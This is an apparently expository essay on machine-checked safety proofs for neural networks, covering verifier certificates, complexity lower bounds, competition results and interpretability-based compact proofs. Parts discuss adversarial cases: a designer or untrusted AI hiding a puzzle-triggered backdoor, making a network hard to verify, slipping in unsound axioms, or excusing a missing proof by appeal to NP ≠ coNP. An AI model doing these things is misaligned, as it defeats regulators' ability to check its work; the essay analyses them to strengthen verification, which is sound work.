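Using a proof system stronger than Lean means trusting a new axiom. One example is "Lean is consistent", which Lean cannot prove unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Most mathematicians would accept that axiom. Some axioms about infinite sets are stronger still, and confidence in them rests on decades of work in which nobody has found a contradiction.

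An untrusted AI must not choose such axioms. Suppose Q's checker accepts a proof that an unsafe network is safe. Lean can confirm both the acceptance and a counterexample to the network's safety, so with the axiom it can derive a contradiction, and from that the safety of every network. Testing could reveal such a flaw but could not rule it out. The axiom "this network is safe", discussed earlier, is the extreme case.

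Lean already offers one such shortcut, a command called native_decide. It lets a proof run a compiled program and accept its answer, instead of having the kernel check each step. Long calculations shrink to one line, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a regulator can see when a proof uses this command and refuse the proof.

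The rounding, counting and abbreviations in the earlier examples follow from ordinary mathematics, which Lean's existing axioms cover. An AI that writes safety proofs in Lean can therefore use far stronger rules than branch-and-bound does, without anyone having to trust new axioms.

### The certificates that verifiers produce

Most network verifiers use proof systems near the bottom of the ladder. Marabou, one of the few that output proofs, writes a branch-and-bound tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf, like those for the toy network at the start. The tree also contains lemmas for bounds that follow from a ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5.

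*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced these certificates and tested them on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Marabou found 113 of 180 properties to be true. The proofs of those properties had 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each, compared with 2^300 possible on/off patterns. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors, and a slower solver with exact arithmetic proved each of those cases in under 20 seconds. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time.

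In their work on shortening these proofs, Isac and colleagues report proof sizes for a wider range of networks. They measure size by counting the lists of multipliers, one for each leaf or lemma. The table shows averages over the true properties that every version of the verifier could prove.

| Networks | ReLUs per network | Lists before trimming | Lists after trimming | Checking time before and after |
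|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s, 8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s, 3 s |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 6 s, 1 s |
| Cora (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s, 266 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s, 0.1 s |

The number of lists depends on more than the number of ReLUs. The Cora networks have almost six times as many ReLUs as the ACAS Xu networks but need far fewer lists, perhaps because each of their properties covers only a small region around one image.

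The trimming method works backwards from each contradiction to find the lemmas it used, and deletes the rest. It can also drop a lemma that the contradiction doesn't need. For example, if the constraints add up to −2 and any negative number would do, it can drop a lemma that contributed only −1. With a 16-gigabyte limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting unused lemmas during the run eliminated these failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107.

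Each leaf can be small. Gokavarapu proves that if linear inequalities in d variables contradict each other, some d + 1 or fewer of them already do, and that exact fractions suffice as multipliers. A certificate becomes very long only if it has many cases or lemmas, so better arithmetic within each leaf would not make the branch-and-bound proof of the parity network short.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, use another format, which leaves out the multipliers and stores only the tree of splits. Their checker, which has about 800 lines of code, solves each leaf again with a commercial optimiser. They tested it on 400 problems, with networks of up to several thousand neurons. The certificates are smaller, but one must now also trust the optimiser, which uses floating-point arithmetic. If a leaf still contains on/off choices for the optimiser to search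 through, checking it may take exponential time, and the tree is then no longer a proof in the sense used here.

### From trees to clauses

A newer tool, *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the stronger system of resolution and connects Marabou to a satisfiability solver. Whenever a case ends in a contradiction, PICID works out which on/off choices the contradiction depends on and records a clause that rules out that combination everywhere. The final proof derives the empty clause from these clauses by resolution, in a standard format that an independent checker can read.

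On ACAS Xu, PICID proved 95 properties, compared with 82 for a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, and the checker fully confirmed 94 of the 95 proofs. PICID also handled image classifiers with 512 to 1,024 neurons. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that uses stronger bounding methods, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties, but only 58 of its proofs passed their check. Another 22 exceeded the time or memory limits, and the remaining 55 properties came without a proof. A verifier's stronger reasoning is of limited use to a client who doesn't trust the verifier until the proof format can express that reasoning.

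Clauses would not help with the parity network. The proof has to rule out every on/off pattern in which exactly 51 of the 101 inputs are on the upper side, and there are about 2 × 10^29 such patterns. Under the triangle bounds, a clause can rule out one of these patterns only if it includes all 51 of its upper-side inputs, so each pattern needs its own clause. Verifiers such as PICID also tighten the range of each ReLU as they go. This has no effect until 50 inputs are on one side, so one clause could then cover at most 51 patterns, and the proof would still need more than 10^27 clauses.

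Some verifiers already use cutting planes internally. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which uses cuts from an integer-programming solver to improve its bounds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cuts from cases the verifier has already closed. GCP-CROWN's bounds are sound only if the cuts are valid, so a certificate for a GCP-CROWN run would also need to show where each cut comes from.

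The checkers have improved separately from the proof rules. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Marabou's own checker is C++ code that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement written and proved correct in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. This proof makes the checker more trustworthy but does not shorten the certificates. To shorten them, the prover has to stop writing trees of cases. It could instead prove a general fact, such as the rounding argument for the parity network, and apply it to the network at hand.

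## Whether trained networks resemble the hard cases

A developer needs a safety proof for only one trained network. NP ≠ coNP implies only that some of the infinitely many possible networks lack short safety proofs, and the known examples encode logic puzzles that nobody would train a network to contain. The limit may therefore be irrelevant in practice.

Other fields lend this argument some support. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, takes exponential time on specially built problems but is fast on nearly every problem people use it for. The satisfiability solvers used in chip design, mentioned earlier, are another example.

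But a theorem about the worst case gives no reason to think that a particular network is easy. The argument must also assume that hard networks are too fragile or too rare to come out of training, or that trained networks have some feature that makes them easy.

### Noise does not remove the hard cases

If hard networks depended on exact coincidences between weights, tiny random errors would break those coincidences, and training would almost never produce such a network. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to test explanations of this kind. An adversary picks the worst problem, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the analyst averages the algorithm's running time over the noise. A version of the simplex method takes polynomial time by this measure, which helps explain why its bad cases rarely turn up.

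*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies the same test to neural networks. An adversary picks a ReLU network. Every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and each resulting value is cut off at −2 and 2 and rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. The verifier receives the noisy network and must always answer correctly for that network.

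By the theorem, no such verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the network's size, its number of digits and 1/σ for every network the adversary might pick, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of questions that a randomised program can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most theorists believe it does not contain NP. The theorem holds even for σ = 2^−11, about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer whose original weights lie between −1 and 1.

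The problem stays hard when the weights are noisy because the gap between the maximum outputs of safe and unsafe networks grows with the network. In Sälzer and Lange's construction, the maximum outputs for a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ by only 1, however large the formula is, so accumulated noise could hide the difference in a large network. Soltanalian instead starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses, even if every formula is of one kind or the other. The network for a formula with m clauses has a maximum output of exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment breaks. The maximum is therefore m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for the other kind. A threshold halfway between these two values is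 m/60, or about 0.017m, from each. Noise of 0.0005 per weight shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and the chance that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

This theorem limits the running time of verifiers, not the length of proofs. But the same construction also limits proof length, under a stronger assumption than NP ≠ coNP. Suppose that, in some sound proof system, at least 1% of the noisy copies of every safe network had safety proofs of polynomial length. A prover could then convince a sceptic that a formula is unsatisfiable:

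1. Both sides translate the formula into one of Håstad's two kinds and build the network.
2. The sceptic draws the noise at random and sends the noisy network to the prover.
3. The prover replies with a short safety proof, if there is one.

Suppose some proof system had short safety proofs for at least 1% of the noisy copies of every safe network. If the formula is satisfiable, the noisy network is almost always unsafe and so has no safety proof. If it is unsatisfiable, the prover succeeds at least 1% of the time, so a thousand rounds are enough to tell the cases apart. Every problem in coNP would then have short interactive proofs of this kind, which Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. Unless the hierarchy does collapse to that level, every proof system has safe networks for which fewer than 1% of the noisy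 copies have short proofs.

Hard networks are therefore not fragile, at least at this level of noise, which is smaller than the rounding error from storing such weights in 8 bits. They could still be rare, because the adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

### Random formulas need long resolution proofs

Studying random formulas is a natural way to look for evidence on whether hard formulas are rare. In *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (1988), Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi considered formulas with n variables and a fixed number of randomly chosen clauses per variable. With enough clauses, such a formula is almost surely unsatisfiable, and they proved that its shortest resolution refutation almost surely has exponential length. *Hard Clique Formulas for Resolution* (2026) states the bound for three-term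 clauses as 2^Ω(n).

*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) outlines a later proof of this kind of result. For each line of a refutation, the proof counts the fewest clauses of the formula needed to derive it. An original clause has a count of one. The final empty clause has a count of at least a fixed fraction of n, because every smaller set of clauses in a random formula is satisfiable. Each resolution step combines two earlier lines, so the new line's count is at most twice the larger of theirs, and some line in between must need a medium-sized set of clauses. In a random formula, any set of that size has many variables that occur only once in it. All of these variables must appear in the line, so the line is very long.

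Fixing some of the variables at random makes any given long line true, and so removes it, with overwhelming probability. If the refutation had fewer than (1 + ε)^n lines, for some small ε > 0, one could remove all its long lines at once. But the remaining lines would still refute a formula that cannot be refuted without a long line, which is a contradiction.

Random formulas become easy to refute once they have enough clauses. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* describes a simple method for formulas with n variables and cn² clauses, where c is above ⅔. Each variable x occurs in about 3cn clauses. Setting x to true leaves about half of these with only two terms each, and more than n random two-term clauses are almost surely contradictory and easy to refute. The same works when x is false, so splitting on one variable is enough. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense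 Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) uses a stronger proof system, a version of Frege, to give polynomial-length proofs for formulas with only about n^1.4 clauses, where resolution still needs more than polynomial length.

Formulas from industry often divide into communities, groups of variables that mostly share clauses with each other. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) shows that random formulas with this structure also lack short resolution refutations if there are not too many communities. Having this structure therefore does not guarantee that real problems are easier.

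None of this transfers directly to trained networks. The lower bound holds for resolution, and a proof of network safety may use much stronger rules, although nobody knows how to refute sparse random formulas briefly in any proof system. The bound also applies to formulas drawn at random, and trained networks are not produced that way. A random formula is unsatisfiable only because of the accumulated effect of its clauses, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights towards the same goal, so if a trained network is safe, there may be a reason that a proof can use. Proofs based on what a network has learned are a way to test this. Finally, the translation turns random formulas into hard networks, but it provides no evidence that training produces networks like them.

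Exponential growth can also start slowly. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

### What verifiers can prove in practice

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with fast bounding on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, solving 94% of the problems. Almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark of tiny networks, and without those the share is 91%. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers had Claude write over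 two months, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems (Cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Text classification (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
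| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, so few of its neurons can switch on or off. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

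The percentages depend on how the problems were chosen. The transformer benchmark leaves out images that a basic method could already verify and images with counterexamples that a standard search could find. Kaulen's figures for a different set of networks avoid this selection, because they cover all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5.0% of the 60,000 problems, even though the training method was meant to make these networks easier to verify.

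For one pair of these networks, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which is more robust. The verifier proved that the standard version classifies 66.0% of images correctly even after small changes, and it timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it proved this for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wider network would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%.

A timeout does not show that no short proof exists, as the parity network illustrates. A successful run is better evidence that a short proof exists, because a verifier that finishes in 100 seconds has carried out an argument of limited length, but only if the verifier is right. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties were true, while the winner proved only 123. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and without known counterexamples or proofs, nobody can tell whether all 200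 of its transformer answers are correct. The organisers eventually want to require proofs.

### One neighbourhood or every input

Large language models with public weights now reach about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest transformer in the competition. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes.

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, meaning that the classification of a given image stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. In the transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values can change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Each value can therefore take at most three levels, so the proof covers about one in 10^5,932 of all possible images. Proofs for 10,000 test images would hardly change this figure, and a new photograph would almost certainly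 fall outside every region they cover.

Froese and colleagues showed by construction that, in the worst case, checking a small region is as hard as checking all inputs. For trained networks, checking a small region is usually far easier, because most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout it. High scores on local robustness are therefore weak evidence of safety on all inputs.

The competition does include properties that cover a whole input space, but only for networks with few inputs. In the Cersyve benchmark, for example, tools try to prove or refute that a safety condition holds in every state of a simple control system. The winner proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. A safety property of a language model would have to cover every possible prompt, and someone would also have to define the forbidden outputs mathematically. The evidence supports the claim that many small trained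 networks have manageable proofs of modest properties, but it does not extend to frontier models.

### Families with short proofs

Some networks are provably easy to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry show in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) that for networks with one hidden layer, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed.

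With two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. A thousand lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 regions. The network is linear in each region, so linear programming can check them one by one. In general, N neurons and n inputs give at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n)

regions, which for fixed n grows like N^n/n!. This also limits proof length. A branch-and-bound tree can stop as soon as a combination of on/off settings becomes impossible, so it needs at most about N times as many cases as there are regions.

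The bound on the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a thousand neurons, it is about 8 × 10^12 with five inputs and close to 2^1000 with the 784 inputs of a small black-and-white image, which is no better than listing every on/off pattern. This growth is consistent with NP-completeness, because the networks that encode formulas have one input per variable. The number of linear pieces can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

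Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a list of linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. The network is linear within any region where the order of the linear functions stays the same. Every ReLU network has an equivalent in this form, but it may be exponentially larger, so converting a hard network does not make it easy. The competition had lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and the winner solved all 32 problems.

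Other restrictions also work. If only k neurons can switch within the region of interest, a proof needs at most 2^k cases, however large the network is. If no weight is negative, raising an input never lowers the output, so the output is highest over a range of inputs when every input is at its maximum. Running the network once at that point proves an upper bound for the whole range.

### Who chooses the network

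A designer who wants a proof can use these facts by limiting the inputs, restricting the weights, training the network so that its safety can be proved, or discarding a network that is hard to prove safe and training another. For a small controller, this may have few drawbacks. No one knows whether a capable language model could satisfy such restrictions.

A designer with something to hide can deliberately make a network hard to verify, so the worst case matters for such networks. The designer could add a component to a working network that produces a forbidden output only when part of the input solves a chosen puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the network is safe, but any safety proof must also show that the puzzle is unsolvable. If the designer chose a puzzle with a solution only they know, the network is unsafe, and perhaps nobody else can find the input that triggers the forbidden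 output. Sälzer and Lange's construction needs only 6,500 ReLUs to encode a puzzle in the form of a logical formula with 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses.

An inspector might notice such a crude addition, but there are subtler methods, including the undetectable backdoors described earlier. The competition has two mild examples. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch, which makes it harder to verify. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 78% of the Relusplitter benchmark, compared with 100% for the winner. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. The winner found 45, PyRAT found 7, and a simple tool that relies on those methods found none.

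A dishonest designer can benefit from choosing a hard network if regulators must find a flaw before they can block a system. If designers must supply a safety proof instead, a sound checker will never approve an unsafe network, and choosing a hard one only makes approval less likely. The same applies to an AI that designs other systems. It could choose a design whose safety is hard to prove and then blame NP ≠ coNP for the missing proof, and it would be difficult to show that a short proof exists without finding one. But nobody has to choose a hard network because of the theorem, so the regulator can reject the excuse and ask for a different design.

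## Experiments on shortening proofs by understanding the network

The parity network has a short safety proof because its designer knew why it was safe. Training may also produce such a reason in a network, even though nobody designed it in. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. If the algorithm is simple, a proof can follow its steps instead of listing inputs or on/off patterns.

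Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, carried out the first systematic test of this idea.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has 8,320 weights, no ReLUs and a single attention head. The 151 networks, each trained from a different random starting point, gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

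An attention head takes a weighted average. It gives each number in the input a score, makes the number's weight proportional to e^score, and scales the weights to add up to 1. In these networks the score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller. The head then copies the numbers it gives weight to, so each number mainly raises the total for the same number in the output. The network outputs the number with the highest total.

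On the input (12, 40, 41, 7), 41 gets about 77% of the weight, 40 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost nothing. With average values for the copying step, 41 finishes about 12 points ahead of 40. The rest of the network typically shifts a total by about 2.5 points, too little to change the answer. But on an input with one 41 and three 40s, the lead is only about 1.5 points, so the network may get it wrong.

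### Three proofs about the same network

The claim to prove is that the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is the record of that calculation for the network in question. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. They devised 102 of these calculations and ran them on the trained networks. (The general arguments are on paper, and the calculations use floating-point numbers without a bound on the rounding errors, so these are not yet proofs that a checker like Lean's would accept.)

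The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the input (12, 30, 41, 7), with maximum 41 and last number 7. The proof checks simpler inputs that keep the same maximum and last number and use at most one other number, such as (12, 12, 41, 7) and (30, 30, 41, 7). If the network gets all the simpler versions right, it also gets the original right, because the original's result is an average of theirs and can't be worse than the worst of them. There are only 87,360 combinations of a maximum, a last number and a smaller third number. Position has little effect in these networks, so the proof assumes the least favourable order for each combination.

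The third proof also uses the way the scores rise. Numbers far below the maximum get hardly any weight, so it barely matters which numbers they are. The proof groups together all numbers that are at least a chosen distance below the maximum and assumes that each affects the answer as badly as the worst of them could. That leaves 2,080 pairs of a maximum and a last number to check. If another number is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong.

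Gross and colleagues repeated the experiment on 604 more networks, some of which read 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The table gives averages over 151 networks for each length.

| Proof | Operations for 4 numbers | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations for 20 numbers | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^148 | Not feasible |
| Use simpler versions of each input | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
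| Group numbers far below the maximum | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

The computation needed for brute force grows exponentially with the number of inputs to compare. With 20 inputs, it would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The computation for the second proof grows only with the square of the number of inputs, and it finished in under two minutes. So for this family of trained networks, knowing the mechanism made it possible to replace an exponential proof with a polynomial one, which NP ≠ coNP does not rule out.

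A guarantee of 88.4% leaves 11.6% of inputs with no proof either way. That may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker would choose from the unproved inputs, and a safety property has to hold for every input. The proof does show which inputs it covers, so an operator could refuse the rest.

### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

A short calculation bounds parts of the network separately, using the worst case for each. Suppose one part adds some number between 0 and 10 to a total, and another part always subtracts the same number. The total never changes, but a proof that bounds the parts separately must allow for a drop of 10. The third proof avoids some of this loss by moving whatever the two parts share into a single term before bounding them. Without this step, the proof is about the same length, but its guarantee for four numbers falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

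Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with one simple pattern. For these proofs, Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was usually tighter for networks whose scores followed the pattern more closely. They also estimated that brute force leaves about 2^30 free numbers unexplained, the second proof about 2^14 and the third about 2^13.

The score table has 64 rows and 64 columns, with one score for each pair of a last number and a number to attend to. It is the product of four weight matrices. Its strongest pattern is, on average, about 620 times as strong as the next. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remaining numbers looked like noise.

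Multiplying out the leftovers in one network showed that they changed the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers change the difference by at most about a quarter of that amount. A shorter proof has to skip this multiplication and assume that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way.

| How the proof bounds the leftovers | Largest possible error | In steps |
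|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out most of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Go through each matrix once, row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

If the error could be 14 steps, the proof can establish that the maximum gets more attention than another number only when the maximum is at least 14 larger. About 40% of four-number inputs have a gap that large between the maximum and the next-largest number. The proofs that use this bound guarantee an average accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 67.5% for those that multiply out most of the matrices.

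Random errors mostly cancel. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 100, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a sum of 10,000. Multiplying matrices together reveals the cancellation in polynomial time. This doesn't work across a layer of ReLUs, because two matrices with ReLUs between them don't reduce to a single matrix.

The loss can also compound with depth. If a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by up to a factor of K, the standard bound multiplies the error from earlier layers by K and adds the layer's own error. With K = 2 and 100 layers, the bound on the first layer's error grows by a factor of 2^100, even if the actual error fades away. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow for why such errors don't build up.

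### Adding on a circle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to a layer of 512 ReLUs. Their transformers add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as angles on a circle. Yip and colleagues discovered that the ReLU layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is

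∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 59 and the cosine is 1.

A proof can bound the error of the rectangles using only their positions and widths and a limit on the slope of the curve. The same bound covers every a, b and c, and computing it takes a few steps per neuron instead of a run on each of the 3,481 input pairs. For the four values of k that the main network uses, the proved bound on the error is between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the true error is between 3% and 5%. The mechanism therefore gives a short and informative proof about the layer, but the proof overstates the error by a factor of more than ten and doesn't establish the accuracy of the whole network.

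### When the explanation is wrong

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and the network is given two and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in a row. Their explanation describes an idealised network that treats all 14,400 pairs alike, apart from relabelling, so one run is enough to check it on every pair. The proof bounds the difference between the real network and the idealised one. The real network is proven correct on a pair if the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one by more than this bound.

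The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Brute force showed that those networks were just as accurate, but many of them lacked part of the structure in the explanation. Excluding the networks that visibly didn't fit the explanation, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. A proof based on an earlier published explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

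The calculation never overstates the network's accuracy, whatever explanation it uses, so a false explanation can waste time but cannot get a bad network approved. An untrusted AI can therefore supply the explanations, just as it can supply the proofs.

### Attempts on language models

In all the experiments so far, people wrote a separate proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead proposes a general recipe that would work for any model with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activity in all of the model's layers with one list of features. The recipe turns that description into a proof.

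The experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The proofs gave informative bounds for a single layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron, because the proof treats features one at a time. A crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps did better. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, this crosscoder preserved 63% of the performance of its full description, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

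Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a premise of such proofs, that the readable description matches what the model does. They used verifiers to bound the difference between layers of GPT-2 and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them, for inputs close to given sentences. The bounds get worse in later layers. Searches for bad inputs also found larger differences there, so overestimation by the verifiers is not the only cause. Retraining the simpler network for layer 6 lowered the proved bound by about 90% without changing GPT-2, which shows that better explanations were available. But the verifiers could not yet compute bounds for a set of inputs through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately.

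*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a related method by Hadad and colleagues that searches for a small part of a network and proves that this part agrees with the whole network over a region of inputs. According to the paper, both this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

### The cost of reading a trillion weights

Even with a perfect explanation of a network, the proof would get longer as the network grows. If a proof never uses a particular weight, the property it proves must hold for every value of that weight. In most networks, a large enough change to almost any weight can make the property false. A proof about a network with p weights therefore has to account for nearly all of them, so its length grows at least in proportion to p. Yip and colleagues call this the information-theoretic limit. Exceptions include networks whose final step clips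 the output to the allowed range.

For the largest public models, p is about 10^12. At 16 bits per weight, the statement alone takes up two terabytes. The third proof about the four-number networks uses about 250 operations per weight. At the same rate, a proof about a network with a trillion weights would take 2.5 × 10^14 operations, or about three days on a processor that does a billion operations per second.

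A proof in Lean would take far more computation. With one line per weight, it would be about 57,000 times as long as Alpöge's original 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took 21 hours to build on a powerful server. One such server would need about 140 years to build the longer proof, although 57,000 servers could finish in a day if its parts were independent. A small checker specialised in arithmetic would make more sense.

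The table compares this linear cost with faster growth, assuming a large data centre that performs 10^21 operations a second.

| Proof length for p weights | Steps when p = 10^12 | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10^12 | A billionth of a second |
| p² | 10^24 | 17 minutes |
| p³ | 10^36 | 32 million years |
| p^(log₂ p) | 10^478 | Never |

The linear minimum is no obstacle to a developer with enough compute to train the network. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens require about 6 × 10^25 operations, more than a proof of length p². But a polynomial length can still be impractical, as p³ already is. The proof that uses simpler versions of each input grows with the cube of the number of possible values. With 64 values, it takes little compute. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the cube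 is 10^15, before counting the work per combination or the model's many layers.

### What an AI could add

An AI that was good at finding mechanisms could do this work for every part of a network and for every new network. It could try thousands of explanations for each part and keep the one that gave the best guarantee. Nobody would have to understand the explanation, so it could be much longer or stranger than anything a person would come up with. For the rearrangement networks with a guarantee of 0%, it could look for the mechanism they use instead. It could also look for reasons particular errors cancel, like the trick that doubled the guarantee of the third proof. No theorem rules out short reasons of this kind in the networks that training produces.

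If part of the network has no mechanism to find, the proof has to handle that part another way. It can assume the worst about the part's effect, which is enough if the rest of the network keeps the output far enough from the forbidden range. It can also split into cases, which is easy for twenty unexplained ReLUs but can be hopeless for a thousand. A network with a large unexplained part that could push the output into the forbidden range is as hard for this method as for branch-and-bound.

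The undetectable backdoors described earlier show why it is unsafe for the checker to treat unexplained weights as random noise whose effects cancel. Under the same cryptographic assumptions, any fast test that accepted an honest trainer's random weights as harmless noise would almost always accept the backdoored ones too. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but such estimates would not be proofs, and they could miss untypical behaviour such as a backdoor.

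## Building systems that have short safety proofs

A developer who cannot explain part of a network can build a different system instead. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short safety proof, but the developer needs only one system that does the job and has a short proof.

### One extra ReLU

The networks that encode formulas show how much this freedom can be worth. For a formula with n variables, the safety property is that the output y stays below n/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, y never rises above n/2 − 1, but there may be no short proof of this. Now add one ReLU at the end, so that the network outputs

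y′ = t − ReLU(t − y), where t = n/2 − ½

The new output y′ is the smaller of y and t. A ReLU's output is never negative, so y′ is never above t, and the new network is safe. The proof takes one line, works for every formula and doesn't depend on any of the earlier weights.

If the original network is safe, y is always below t and the extra ReLU changes nothing. The two networks give the same output on every input, but the new one has a one-line safety proof, while the original may have no short proof. There may also be no short proof that the two networks are equivalent. So the length of a safety proof depends on how a developer implements a function, as well as on what the function computes.

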